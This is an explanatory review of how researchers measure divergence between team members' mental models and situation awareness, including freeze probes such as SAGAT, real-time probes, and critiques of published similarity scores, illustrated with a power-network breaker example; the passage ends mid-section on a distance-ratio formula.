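# Measuring how far partners' mental models diverge during extended work, in human teams and between people and AI agents

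## What does it mean for two partners' pictures of a task to diverge?

People who work together on a long job each have a picture of what they are trying to achieve, how far they have got, and what the other person is doing. Those pictures can diverge without either partner noticing. Psychologists who study teams have been trying to measure this divergence for decades, mostly in aircrews and military units, and it can also occur between a person and an AI system. The National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) concludes that a team of people and AI will not outperform either working alone unless, among other conditions, the people can understand and predict what the system does.

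Two engineers are restoring a power network after a storm, one from a control room and the other at a substation. A breaker, a switch that stops the current when open and lets it through when closed, controls the supply to a dead line. At 14:10 the breaker is open, and both engineers know it. At 14:25 the field engineer closes it and reports this over a crowded radio channel, but the controller misses the message. She still believes the breaker is open, as it was at 14:10, and may now send a repair crew to a line that carries current.

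### Mental models and situation awareness

Both engineers know that an open breaker stops the current, that this one feeds the hospital line, and that he does the switching while she decides the order. This knowledge is part of a *mental model*, a person's internal representation of how a task, system or team works, used to explain and predict. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) trace the idea to cognitive psychology, where it applied to individuals. A *shared mental model* is the overlap or compatibility of team members' mental models of the task and the team.

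The task half covers procedures, equipment and likely contingencies. The team half covers roles, responsibilities and who has to tell whom what. A written exam can test the team half. In 1952 Hemphill and Rush asked members of B-29 bomber crews multiple-choice questions about the duties of seven crewmates. Those who scored better also earned better ratings for their work as crews, according to Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas, in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*.

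The controller would do well on such an exam. What has failed her is *situation awareness* (SA), a person's current knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The psychologist and engineer Mica Endsley gave the term its best-known definition, which Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, describe as commonly accepted, though researchers still argue over it. Endsley divides SA into three levels:

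- Level 1 is perception of the relevant facts: the breaker is closed.
- Level 2 is comprehension of what they mean for the job: the line beyond it is live.
- Level 3 is projection into the near future: a crew that starts work on that line will get hurt.

Each level builds on the one below, so an error at the bottom tends to spread upwards, as it did when the controller missed one message and ended up with all three levels wrong.

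*Team SA* is the degree to which each team member has the situation awareness (SA) that their own job requires. *Shared SA* is the degree to which members have the same SA on the matters that both need to know. If the field engineer overlooks a fault in a tool that concerns only him, team SA drops but shared SA does not change. If both engineers believe that the breaker is open when it is closed, their shared SA on that point is perfect but their team SA is poor.

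A rival school defines SA as a continuous process of perceiving and acting. Saner and colleagues quote its definition of team SA as "coordinated perceptions and coordinated actions". The definition affects how researchers measure SA, because they will want to question people if they think of it as knowledge and watch them if they think of it as a process.

### Slow and fast knowledge

A questionnaire about breakers, lines and responsibilities could show the two engineers agreeing on every item and still miss the one fact that endangers the crew. Cooke, Salas and colleagues (2000) distinguish two kinds of knowledge in *Measuring Team Knowledge*. They use "team mental model" for what members bring to a job from training and experience, which they expect to change over weeks or months. They use "team situation model" for the understanding of the current situation, which forms during the work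 and changes as fast as the situation does. In plain terms, these are slow knowledge (how the system works, who does what) and fast knowledge (the state of things now).

The choice of method depends on how quickly the knowledge being measured changes. Interviews, questionnaires and ratings of how closely concepts relate take time, and people usually complete them away from the task. This matters little when the knowledge is stable, but Cooke and colleagues thought such methods too slow and too detached from the immediate situation to measure knowledge that changes quickly. They saw more promise in observation and in records of speech and action made during the work, and they noted that researchers had begun to use short queries about the current situation. Repeated queries can disrupt a team, and they capture its knowledge only at separate moments. Continuous records don't interrupt the work,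 but they are hard to interpret.

The border between slow and fast knowledge is not sharp. Two engineers who both see that the breaker is closed but remember the wiring differently will disagree about which streets have power. The difference in their slow knowledge has led to a difference in their fast knowledge, at Level 2. Slow knowledge also changes during a long job. Cooke and colleagues expect it to change faster in a team than in an individual, since a change in any one member can change what the team as a whole knows. If the field engineer rigs a temporary cable on the third day of the repairs, the controller's ideas of how the network works and of its present state are both out of date.

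Researchers don't use these terms consistently. The National Academies committee, for instance, includes the perception of current states in its description of a mental model. Two studies that both report on "shared mental models" may therefore have measured different things, so it helps to check what the researchers asked.

### Agreement and correctness

*Similarity* is how closely two partners' answers or knowledge structures match, whether or not they are right. (A knowledge structure is the pattern of relations a person sees among the concepts of a task.) *Accuracy* is how closely one partner's answers or knowledge structure matches the facts or an expert standard. Suppose a researcher asks both engineers which line is feeding the hospital, and the true answer is the north line.

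| | At least one partner is right | Neither partner is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer** | Both answer "north" | Both answer "south" |
| **Different answers** | One answers "north", the other "south" | One answers "south", the other "east" |

Cooke and colleagues give an invented example that fills all four cells. A pilot and a navigator take a ten-question test and give the same answer to six questions, so their similarity is 60 percent. The pilot gets four right and the navigator six, for an average accuracy of 50 percent. The other figures in the example imply that both are right on four questions, both give the same wrong answer on two, only the navigator is right on two, and they give different wrong answers on the last two. The similarity score would still be 60 percent if all six matching answers were wrong.

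When a question has only two possible answers, such as "Is the breaker open or closed?", partners who disagree cannot both be wrong, so the bottom right cell stays empty however much or little they know.

Of the four cells, the one where partners agree and are wrong is the hardest to detect from inside the team, because nothing they say to each other will conflict. Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 is the standard example. In December 1972, its crew were so focused on a faulty landing-gear light that they failed to notice the autopilot had disengaged, and the aircraft descended into the Florida Everglades. If someone had asked each crew member whether the autopilot was on, their answers would presumably have matched, and only a comparison with the instruments would have shown the problem.

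Researchers disagree about whether partners who hold the same wrong picture have shared situation awareness (SA). Jones and Endsley, in a 2002 scheme that Saner and colleagues build on, count two identical wrong answers as shared but inaccurate SA. Saner and colleagues hold that partners truly share SA only if their understanding is also accurate. The looser usage suits the study of drift better because it lets researchers report agreement and accuracy separately. A single score that falls both when partners disagree and when they are jointly mistaken doesn't show which happened. The difference matters because partners can settle a disagreement by talking, but they need new evidence from outside to correct a joint mistake.

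When people report what they know in their own words rather than answering fixed questions, omissions make it harder to measure how well their accounts match. Saner and colleagues give the example of a situation that consists of seven true facts. One person reports seven facts, which looks complete, but two are false and two true ones are missing. The other reports five, one of them false. Both accounts include the same three true facts and the same false one, each includes at least one true fact that the other omits, and one of the seven facts appears in neither. Comparing the two accounts alone would not reveal that missing fact.

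Measuring accuracy requires *ground truth*, a record of the actual situation, which the instructor can supply in a simulated exercise. Outside simulations, people seldom know the whole truth about a situation, so similarity is often easier to measure than accuracy. Neither score shows how much an error matters. Saner and colleagues point out that a driver can track signs, lights and traffic well and still miss the one car on a collision course. Similarly, two engineers may agree on nineteen facts out of twenty but differ on the most important one, such as a fact about the breaker.

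### Why specialists can differ without diverging

Not every difference between partners' pictures of a task is a fault. Cooke and colleagues note that "share" can mean to have in common (as people share a belief) or to divide up (as people share a dessert), and that discussions of shared knowledge mix the two senses. A surgeon and a nurse need some knowledge in common, but the nurse doesn't need to know everything the surgeon knows. If two people knew exactly the same things, there would be little point in having both, and several theorists whom Cooke and colleagues review think complete overlap would harm a team, partly because it invites groupthink.

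*Divergence* is a difference between partners' beliefs about something they must agree on for the work to succeed. The field engineer knows which bolts on the substation housing have rusted, and the controller knows how much load the neighbouring district is drawing. These differences are not divergence as long as neither partner's work depends on what the other knows. A difference in their beliefs about the breaker's position would be divergence, because both partners act on it.

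Stout and colleagues give a more detailed example from a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a flight officer who runs the radar. The pilot probably doesn't need to understand in detail how the radar works, but he should know when crucial flight information is missing from the radar scope so that he can supply it. On their account, partners need compatible knowledge, which lets each interpret and predict what the other does, and it doesn't matter how much their knowledge overlaps.

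The ten-question test shows how one might tell specialisation from confusion. Cooke and colleagues assign the odd-numbered questions to the pilot's job and the even-numbered ones to the navigator's. The pilot gets two of the five questions right in each set, and the navigator gets three. Neither knows his own job better than his partner's, so specialisation does not explain their mismatched answers. If each had known all the answers for his own job and none of his partner's, their answers might have been even less similar, yet they could have made a good crew.

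Whoever measures divergence has to decide, preferably before collecting any answers, which matters both partners need to agree on. Stout and colleagues concede that it is difficult to say which portions of knowledge those are without empirical work. Someone who lists too many will count healthy specialisation as divergence, and someone who lists too few will miss differences that matter, such as the one over the breaker. The list may also need revision over a long job. For example, only the field engineer needs to know how much fuel is left in his generator until the controller makes a plan that relies on it.

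Partners' pictures of a task can diverge because one partner knows something the other doesn't, even if their beliefs don't contradict each other. In another example from Cooke and colleagues, a pilot knows of a threat at point A and a co-pilot knows of a threat at point B, but the co-pilot keeps quiet out of deference. Together they know of both threats, but the crew may still fly to point B because the pilot doesn't know about the threat there.

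### What one partner thinks the other believes

The co-pilot's silence and the missed radio message both involve something that neither partner's beliefs about the task can capture. The field engineer believes that the breaker is closed. The controller believes that it is open. And the field engineer thinks that the controller believes it is closed, because he told her so. A measure can target any of these: what A believes about the task, what B believes about it, or what A thinks B believes. (Where B is an AI agent, some part of its record, such as its plan, notes or action log, has to stand in for the belief.)

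Linguists use the term "common ground" for what people take each other to know. Clark (1996), in *Common ground*, argues that when we act with others, we rely on our information "only in that part we think they share with us". Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, say that partners have to update their common ground moment by moment. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, add that each party is partly responsible for sustaining it. The field engineer is willing to repeat the message but has no reason to think that he should.

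A method from the study of couples makes the distinction measurable. Purnine and Carey, in *Dyadic coorientation*, had 76 cohabiting couples report their own sexual preferences and also their partners'. Answers of this kind allow three comparisons:

- *Agreement* compares A's own answers with B's own answers.
- *Understanding* compares A's guesses about B with what B actually answered.
- *Perceived agreement* compares A's own answers with A's guesses about B.

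The engineers don't agree at all about the breaker, each is wrong about what the other believes, and both think they agree completely. Drift goes unnoticed when all three are true, whereas partners who know they disagree can at least start to argue about it.

Scoring how well partners know each other's views can be simple. Jenkins and Rentsch, in a 1995 study that Cooke and colleagues describe, asked team members to rate the importance of various matters and to guess a teammate's ratings, then added up the absolute differences. If B rates three goals 5, 2 and 4 and A guesses 4, 2 and 1, the score is 1 + 0 + 3 = 4, and a perfect guess would score zero. This score predicted team effectiveness better than the similarity of the members' own views did. That is only one study, and Purnine and Carey report that researchers rarely use the couples' method because they are unsure how best to calculate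 its variables. The method also requires each partner to answer twice. Without the guesses, though, a researcher can establish that the partners' beliefs differ but not whether the partners know it.

### Three families of measure

The available methods differ in what researchers observe. In one group, researchers observe partners' answers to questions about the task. In a freeze probe, for example, the researcher stops the work, hides the displays and questions each partner separately; the standard version is SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. In a second group, researchers observe how people organise what they know. In an example from *Team cognition in healthcare simulation*, members of a surgical team sorted twenty tasks, such as inserting a catheter or closing the incision, by who should do them and when, so the researcher could compare their arrangements. In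 the third group, researchers observe what partners say to each other as they work. This requires no interruption and can continue for as long as the job does, but it depends on people talking. Stout and colleagues warn that when a crew never mentions something, a researcher cannot be certain whether they were unaware of it or didn't bring it up.

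## What does stopping the work and questioning both partners reveal?

A researcher can find out what two partners believe about a breaker by asking both at the same moment, when neither can look up the answer or consult the other. SAGAT, the standard freeze probe, meets these conditions. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) combined 14 earlier reviews of ways to measure situation awareness. The reviews covered 38 tools and at least 477 studies, and SAGAT had the most extensive evidence of validity.

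### How SAGAT works

The preparation takes longer than the questioning because researchers first have to establish what each role needs to know, usually through a *goal-directed task analysis*. In *Modeling and Measuring Situation Awareness in Individuals and Teams*, Gonzalez, Saner and colleagues explain that analysts first identify the goals and sub-goals of a job, then the decisions each goal requires, then the information a person needs for each decision. Much of the material for the analysis comes from interviews with people who know the job well.

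In the power network, one of the controller's goals is to get damaged lines repaired, and one of her decisions is whether to send a crew now. She needs to know the position of the breaker (Level 1, perception), whether the line beyond it is live (Level 2, comprehension) and whether the line will be safe when the crew arrives in twenty minutes (Level 3, projection). A researcher studying divergence would repeat the analysis for the field engineer and mark the items that appear on both lists.

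Each item then becomes a question. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* recommends clear questions that cover only what matters to the operator's awareness and have answers that are easy to mark right or wrong. These rules allow "Is the breaker open or closed?" but not "Is the repair going well?" Choosing the questions is the least objective part of the method. As Moens and colleagues point out, anyone can mark the answers, but the choice of questions requires experts, and the published instructions for the task analysis are vague in places.

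Moens and colleagues also collect the recommended practice for the simulation itself:

1. Participants practise answering questions in three to five training trials.
2. The researcher stops the simulation at random moments, at least two or three times per scenario. The first stop comes no earlier than three minutes in, and later ones follow at intervals of three to six minutes.
3. The researcher hides the displays and anything else that would give the answers away.
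4. Participants answer about 10 to 15 questions on all three levels of SA, in no more than two minutes.
5. The simulation resumes.
6. The researcher marks the answers against ground truth and keeps the results for different stops and different levels apart.

The random timing matters because a controller who expects a stop at 14:30 can memorise her screen at 14:29.

Salmon, Stanton and colleagues argue in *Situation Awareness Measurement* that a true measure of a team requires testing all its members simultaneously, even when they work in different places. The field engineer closed the breaker at 14:25. If the researcher had asked the controller about it at 14:24 and the engineer at 14:26, their answers would have differed even if both were right.

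### Five ways to compare two answers

Jones and Endsley's 2002 scheme sorts each pair of answers into one of five outcomes, based on whether the answers match and which partners, if any, are right. Suppose the researcher stops the engineers' work at 14:30 and asks each of them whether each of five lines is live, dead or under repair.

| Line | True state | Controller | Field engineer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
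| 1 | Live | Live | Live | Both right |
| 2 | Live | Dead | Live | Only the engineer is right |
| 3 | Dead | Dead | Live | Only the controller is right |
| 4 | Under repair | Dead | Live | Both wrong, different answers |
| 5 | Under repair | Dead | Dead | Both wrong, same answer |

If the two engineers talked, they would settle lines 2 and 3, where one can correct the other. Neither has the right answer on line 4, so they would find out that they disagree but not who is right.

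The scheme works well when every answer is plainly right or wrong, but many questions are harder to mark. For example, when asked about the condition of six missing people, one partner may get four right and the other a different four.

### Seventeen trainees in a rescue exercise

Saner and colleagues tried to build a score for partly right answers. They studied 17 trainees at the US military's Joint Personnel Recovery Agency, which coordinates the return of missing or captured people. The trainees worked through five scenarios in three days, starting with a capsized fishing boat and ending with a hostile country shooting down a US aircraft and taking the survivors hostage. In each scenario, they planned for two hours and then spent another three or four carrying out the plan.

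The trainees sat in four separate groups: Army, Navy, Special Operations, and a joint group that oversaw the whole effort. They communicated by e-mail, chat, fax and a shared bulletin board, and they changed groups between scenarios. Senior staff outside the exercise fed in new incidents and recorded the correct answers.

The researchers stopped each scenario three times at random, for 15 stops in all, and did not let the trainees communicate during them. At every stop the trainees answered the same seven queries in the same order. The first was how many incidents they were aware of. The others covered which incidents staff had verified, who was coordinating each rescue, how many people were missing and in what condition, how serious the threat was, which staff sections knew, and what further resources the rescue needed. The trainees answered these six for each incident they had counted,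 so anyone who missed an incident gave no answers about it.

Seven queries are fewer than the recommended 10 to 15, and researchers normally vary the order. Saner and colleagues had little choice about the number, because the person who supplied the correct answers was also running the exercise.

For each trainee they calculated two scores. The first, which they call "inflated SA", is the proportion of all answers that were correct. The second, "true SA", leaves the count of incidents out of that average and uses it as a multiplier instead:

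count accuracy = 1 − |reported − actual| / actual

If three incidents have occurred and a trainee reports four, the count accuracy is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. If 60 percent of that trainee's other answers are correct, the true SA is 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40. A trainee who reports two incidents gets the same multiplier, although missing an incident is a different mistake from imagining one.

They then matched every trainee with every other, which gives 17 × 16 / 2 = 136 pairs, and compared the two partners' scores on each query:

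similarity = 1 − |(p1 − p2) / (p1 + p2)|

Here p1 and p2 are the proportions each partner got right. With scores of 0.8 and 0.4, the similarity is 1 − 0.4/1.2 = 0.67. If both partners score zero, the fraction is undefined, and Saner and colleagues set the similarity to zero. The average over all seven queries is the pair's "inflated shared SA".

To get "true shared SA", they left out the first query and corrected for both partners' errors in counting incidents. They expressed each partner's error as a proportion of the actual number, squared the two errors, added them and took the square root:

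shared error = √(e1² + e2²)

They multiplied the average similarity by what they call the inverse of this error, which must mean one minus the error if it is to match the individual correction. If three incidents have occurred and one partner reports four while the other reports two, the errors are +0.33 and −0.33, the shared error is 0.47 and the multiplier is 0.53. An average similarity of 0.75 then falls to 0.40.

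The corrections lowered the mean individual score from 0.27 to 0.21 and the mean shared score from 0.60 to 0.40. The drop in the shared score reflects both the removal of the first query and the penalty for miscounting, and the published averages don't show how much each contributed. No trainee answered everything correctly at any of the 15 stops. In 23 percent of the comparisons, a pair had a perfect similarity score on the number of incidents but only partial scores on the details.

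Saner and colleagues also looked for conditions associated with high shared SA. They expected pairs in or near the joint group to score highest, since information was supposed to pass through that group. This was true in the first scenario, but the pattern had reversed by the fifth, and pairs further from the joint group scored higher over the whole exercise. The specialist groups may have learned to pass information directly to each other. Pairs in which both partners had done this kind of rescue work before also scored higher, but only three trainees had that experience, so there were only three such pairs out of 136.

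Each trainee belongs to 16 pairs, so one badly confused person can lower 16 scores. The statistical tests appear to treat the 136 pairs as independent observations, which would make all the results for pairs look more certain than they are.

### What the similarity formula measures

Of the five lines in the table, the controller is right about lines 1 and 3 and the engineer about lines 1 and 2, so each scores 0.4. The formula therefore gives 1 − 0/0.8 = 1, a perfect score, even though the two people gave the same answer on only two of the five lines.

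Similarity can be 1 even when the partners disagree about everything, because the formula compares only how much each partner got right, not which facts. Suppose there are four lines, and the controller is right about only the first two and the engineer about only the last two. Their similarity is 1 because each knows half the facts, yet they disagree about every line.

The result also depends on how the researcher groups the facts. If the five lines in the table count as five separate queries, each partner scores 1 or 0 on each. The similarity is 1 for line 1, where both are right, and 0 for the other four. The average is then 0.2, which is also the proportion of lines on which both partners are right. The same answers score 1 or 0.2, depending on whether the researcher adds them up before or after comparing the partners. Saner and colleagues added them up first, since most of their queries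 covered several incidents at once and a scenario could have up to twelve.

There is a second problem. The formula divides the gap between two scores by their sum, so the same gap costs more when both partners know little:

| Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 (set by the researchers) |

Saner and colleagues require accuracy, but the formula applies that requirement only when somebody scores zero. Two people who each get a tenth of the facts right receive a perfect similarity score of 1. If each then forgets those facts, their similarity score drops to 0.

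The published averages show the effect. The trainees got about 27 percent of the answers right. The proportion that both members of a pair got right cannot exceed the weaker partner's score, so it must have averaged at most about 27 percent. Yet the mean shared score was 0.60 before correction and 0.40 after it. The 0.40 therefore does not mean that a typical pair correctly shared 40 percent of the situation.

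The correction for miscounting also has a flaw. Saner and colleagues squared the errors because they wanted to penalise a pair more when one partner reported too many incidents and the other too few than when both made the same mistake. But squaring removes the sign, so under the procedure as the paper's text describes it, errors of the same size get the same penalty whatever their direction. If there are three incidents and both partners report four, their errors are +0.33 and +0.33, and the shared error is 0.47. If one reports four and the other two, their errors are +0.33 and −0.33, and the shared error is still 0.47, although their counts differ by two.

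They liken the calculation to a standard deviation, but it doesn't divide the sum of squares by the number of values before taking the root. The shared error can therefore exceed 1. If two trainees each report six incidents instead of three, their shared error is 1.41 and the multiplier becomes −0.41. The result is a negative amount of shared awareness, which has no obvious meaning.

It is simpler and better to compare the answers themselves. In the table, both engineers are right about 20 percent of the lines and share a wrong answer about another 20 percent, so their similarity is 40 percent. They disagree about the remaining 60 percent, and in two of those three cases one of them has the right answer. These figures keep agreement and accuracy apart, and the researcher can trace each of them back to a particular line. For the number of incidents, the gap between reports of four and two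 is two, and the gap between reports of four and four is zero. (Even then, two trainees who both report four may have different incidents in mind, so it is safer to ask them to name the incidents.)

Saner and colleagues had only scores to compare, because the staff who marked the trainees' answers did so in real time and could not record exactly what each wrong answer was. They write that their "similarity measure would not be needed" if the necessary knowledge could be broken into items that are simply right or wrong. Anyone designing a new study can often break knowledge down this way, and should at least keep the raw answers.

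When partners answer in their own words, someone has to judge whether two phrasings mean the same thing. Fixed options avoid this, but partners can then match by luck. With three equally likely options, two people who guess will agree a third of the time.

### Do the questions change the answers?

Moens and colleagues report that 11 studies examined whether SAGAT's interruptions harm performance or raise workload, and none found that they did. Some participants have still complained about the interruptions.

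However, a pause could change what people know without changing how well they perform. Critics whom Moens and colleagues cite argue that the questions act as reminders, which affect what participants recall and how relevant it seems to them. Moens and colleagues think researchers still need to establish whether freezing a task alters situation awareness, which seems right because the performance studies don't settle it.

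Much real work also can't be paused. Operators can't freeze a live power network for two minutes, for example. Training exercises can sometimes be interrupted. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military command exercise in which a questionnaire appeared on each staff member's monitor at two set times a day, and the exercise resumed once they had submitted their answers. The set times made this practical but also let people prepare.

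SAGAT may also test memory. Because the screens are blank, a participant with a poor memory may score badly despite having followed the situation well. Gonzalez and Wimisberg examined this in a 2007 experiment that Gonzalez and colleagues summarise. People played a computer simulation over several days and answered questions with the display either covered or in view. Working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind briefly) predicted their scores only when the display was covered. It mattered more for questions about what was on the screen than about what would happen next, and less as people gained practice.

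Moens and colleagues, however, describe a meta-analysis that found no support for a relationship between working memory and SAGAT scores. Both findings could be true if memory matters mainly for beginners. Memory would then distort scores less in studies of long jobs, where partners have plenty of practice.

In the same experiment, scores improved with practice when the display was covered but not when it was visible. This is a reason to keep displays hidden, since a test can't easily distinguish people who understand the situation from those who don't if they can all read the answer off a screen.

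Covering the display makes the answers harder to interpret. A controller who always checks the screen before sending out a crew doesn't need to remember the position of every breaker. If she says "I don't know", she will probably look before she acts, but if she says "open" when the breaker is closed, she may act without looking. Scoring both answers as zero hides this difference, so it makes sense to offer "don't know" as an answer and count it separately.

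The questions may also teach people what to watch. After two stops, the controller will have noticed that the researcher keeps asking about breakers. Researchers usually guard against this by asking a wide range of questions at random times and in random order. Saner and colleagues asked the same seven queries 15 times, so they checked for learning. Scores did not rise between the first and last stops of a scenario or climb steadily from one scenario to the next. But they had designed the scenarios to get progressively harder, which could have hidden an improvement.

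This is the most serious of the three worries for a study of drift. Questions about the breaker direct both partners' attention to the same fact, which would tend to make their answers more alike. Once work resumes, the controller can also call the field engineer to ask about it. The probe may then close the gap that the researcher hoped to observe. A comparison group that does the same job without interruption would help show how often this happens, though the researcher could question those pairs only at the end.

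### Asking while the work continues

Real-time probes question participants without pausing the work. In the best-known version, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the researcher asks one question at a time while the participant keeps working with the displays in view. The participant can postpone the question until a convenient moment. The researcher records whether the answer is right and how long it takes, on the theory that people answer faster if they already know a fact or know where to find it.

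The website *Team SA* describes two teammates playing Rocket League, a fast video game, in a live match that nobody could pause. The investigators did a goal-directed task analysis, as they would have for SAGAT, then asked both players the resulting questions during the match.

SPAM seems to disrupt people more than SAGAT, even though it doesn't stop the work to question them. Endsley (2021) compared the two methods in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*. According to figures that Moens and colleagues report from the reviews, SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in six of 15 studies, while SAGAT did so in none of 11. A possible reason is that SPAM gives people an extra task while they work, whereas SAGAT suspends the work while they answer. However, one study in the construction industry found SPAM less intrusive.

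SAGAT was also more sensitive than SPAM. Sensitivity here is the percentage of studies in which a method detected a difference in SA that the researchers had reason to expect, such as between experts and novices or between two display designs. SAGAT detected the difference in 85.5 percent of 152 studies, and SPAM in 64 percent. In the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with real freezes, large enough samples and separate analysis by question or level, it detected the difference in 94 percent. Moens and colleagues give no similarly filtered figure for SPAM, so 85.5 percent against 64 percent is the safer comparison.

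Two features of SPAM may explain its lower score. People who can postpone a question tend to answer it in a quiet moment, so the researcher learns less about busy moments, when awareness is most likely to fail. SPAM scores also correlate with workload, which suggests that they partly measure how busy people are.

Delayed answers are especially awkward with pairs. If the controller answers immediately and the field engineer answers three minutes later, the situation may have changed in between. The researcher can still score each answer against the facts at the time, but can no longer compare the two answers directly. Asking both partners over a shared radio channel doesn't work either, because the second partner will hear the first one's answer.

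Endsley invented SAGAT, and Moens and colleagues note that all the favourable evidence on its validity in their meta-review comes from her own reviews. Those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers, which eases the concern about independence. Another critic warns that some ways of selecting significant results can exaggerate how well SAGAT predicts performance. Calculating sensitivity also means assuming that the expected difference existed, so a method that correctly found no difference would be counted as having failed.

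There is little evidence on whether this method is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results. One study of nursing students reported a Cronbach's alpha between 0.373 and 0.723. Alpha is higher when people who do well on one question also do well on the others, and researchers commonly look for at least 0.7. A low alpha is less worrying here than for a personality test, since someone can know about the breaker without knowing anything about the hospital's generator.

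Most of this evidence concerns individuals. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between SA and task performance. There is less evidence for teams, but Moens and colleagues cite one review in which shared SA, calculated from SAGAT answers, predicted overall team performance. That supports comparing partners' answers, but it doesn't show which way of comparing them is best.

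Asking people to rate their own awareness is much easier. The most popular tool for this, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), takes a few minutes after the task and works for almost any job, but most studies have found no significant correlation between SART ratings and the accuracy of people's answers to probes. The ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload, and people who have just succeeded at a task may rate themselves too generously. The controller, who doesn't know she missed a message, would presumably rate herself well.

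Confidence is still worth recording alongside the answers. The Quantitative Assessment of Situation Awareness (QUASA) measures both the accuracy of people's answers and their confidence in them. In one study, SART ratings rose with people's confidence on QUASA but fell as their accuracy rose. Confidence also helps show which differences between partners are dangerous. If the controller is certain the breaker is open and the engineer is certain it is closed, neither has a reason to check. The researcher could also ask each partner to guess the other's answer, as Purnine and Carey did with couples.

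### Do partners' pictures need to match?

Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and their colleagues have a more basic objection. Like Stout and colleagues, they argue that partners need compatible pictures of a situation, not identical ones, but their theory of *distributed situation awareness* also treats awareness as belonging to a whole system of people, tools and displays. Salmon's *Distributed Situation Awareness* (2008) opens with a quotation that casts doubt on cognitive science's habit of taking the individual as the unit of analysis.

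Salmon and colleagues quote an early definition along these lines from Artman and Garbis, who describe team SA as a model of a situation "partly shared and partly distributed between two or more agents". Artman and Garbis also place some of the awareness in the objects that a team uses. For example, a control room might have a wall diagram that shows the position of every breaker. The controller and the diagram together may keep perfect track of the network even if she remembers little of it. SAGAT hides the diagram and tests the controller alone, so on this view it measures only one part of the system that holds the awareness.

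The usual reply is that shared SA, by definition, covers only what both partners need to know. CNA's *Defining and Measuring Shared Situational Awareness* likewise describes it as combining the "mission-essential overlapping portions" of individuals' awareness. The breaker's position is one of those portions, and it is hard to see how "open" and "closed" could be compatible beliefs about it.

That answers the objection only if researchers restrict their questions to shared requirements. Saner and colleagues accept this restriction in their theory, but in their exercise they asked everyone the same seven questions and compared the answers of all 136 pairs. Trainees in the specialist groups were supposed to concentrate on their own tasks, so an Army trainee who knew little about a rescue at sea may have been doing his job properly, yet he lowered the score of every pair he belonged to. Some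 of what the researchers counted as poor shared SA could be appropriate specialisation.

The objection also has some force at the higher levels of SA. Both engineers need to know that the breaker is closed, but for the controller this means that no crew should touch the line, while for the field engineer it means that he can move on to the next substation. They should therefore give different answers to "What does this mean for your next step?" A researcher can expect their answers about the state of the breaker to match, but the test for answers about what follows from it is whether both partners could act on them without getting in each other's way. Someone who knows both jobs has to judge that, because a simple comparison of the answers would not show it.

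The distributed approach has so far produced fewer practical measures than SAGAT has. One is the propositional network, a diagram of how pieces of knowledge in a system are linked. Moens and colleagues found that many papers stress the importance of awareness in whole systems, but few describe a specific tool for measuring it, and those that discuss measurement mostly build models. The freeze probe remains the better instrument for two partners who both rely on a list of concrete facts.

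The distributed approach is more useful for explaining a divergence once somebody has found it. A freeze at 14:30 would show that the controller is wrong about the breaker. To find out why, a researcher would have to follow the engineer's message from the substation to the crowded radio channel where she missed it. With only the freeze result, a researcher might easily conclude that she had "lost SA", and Moens and colleagues cite a warning that accident investigators use that phrase to blame people.

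## How is the similarity of two people's knowledge scored, and does it predict performance?

A freeze probe can show that two engineers disagree about which streets have power, but not that they disagree because they remember the wiring differently. Researchers look for such differences by comparing how two people organise the concepts of a job.

Researchers score the similarity of two people's knowledge in three steps. First, they get people to reveal what they know (*elicitation*), for example by asking how closely two concepts are related. Next, they turn the answers into a structure, such as a network of linked concepts (*representation*). Finally, they calculate how well the two people's structures match. *Team mental models* (2000), a review of the techniques then in use, found it unclear which was best. Researchers still choose among several options at each step, and the choice affects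 what they find.

### Ways to elicit knowledge

One of the most common methods is the *relatedness rating*. A researcher lists concepts, usually with the help of experts, and each partner rates every pair, often from 1 (unrelated) to 7 (highly related). The controller might give "breaker position" and "live line" a 7, and "breaker position" and "generator fuel" a 2. Rating n concepts takes n(n − 1)/2 ratings per partner, so 8 concepts need 28 ratings, 14 need 91 and 20 need 190.

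In a *concept map*, people arrange the concepts themselves. *Evaluating shared mental model measures* describes a version in which they put the steps of a job in order, and the researcher counts the links two people's sequences share. Suppose the controller would open the breaker, send the crew, test the line, repair it, and close the breaker, while the field engineer would test the line before sending the crew. Each sequence has four links between consecutive steps, but they share only the one from repairing the line to closing the breaker. Swapping two steps removes three of the four matches, whether or not their order affects anyone's safety.

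In a *card sort*, people put cards into piles. If the piles have labels, such as "the controller's job" and "the field engineer's job", the researcher can compare two people's sorts card by card. Suppose the controller and the field engineer sort ten tasks and agree on nine, but each puts "warn the hospital before switching" in the other's pile. Nobody will warn the hospital, even though they agree on 90 percent of the cards. When people invent their own piles, the labels may not match, so the researcher has to check, for each pair of cards, whether each person put both in the same pile.

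Questionnaires are easier to run. People might rate, on a fixed scale, how strongly they agree that the field engineer should report every switching operation. Their ratings show what they think about each topic, but not how they connect the topics.

For a *causal map*, people rate how strongly each concept increases or decreases each of the others. The effect of A on B may differ from the effect of B on A, so each pair needs two ratings, and eight concepts need 56 ratings instead of 28. Researchers can also let people describe the job in their own words and extract the concepts afterwards. This gives people more freedom, but two partners may mention different concepts, which makes their accounts hard to compare.

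### Comparing the ratings directly

The simplest way to score the similarity of two people's ratings is to correlate them. The result runs from −1 to +1, where +1 means that the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly in step, even if they aren't equal. If the controller rates three pairs 7, 5 and 3 and the engineer rates each pair two points lower, at 5, 3 and 1, the correlation is still +1.

The distance ratio, which researchers normally use for causal maps, does register that gap:

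distance ratio = sum of the absolute differences / largest possible sum

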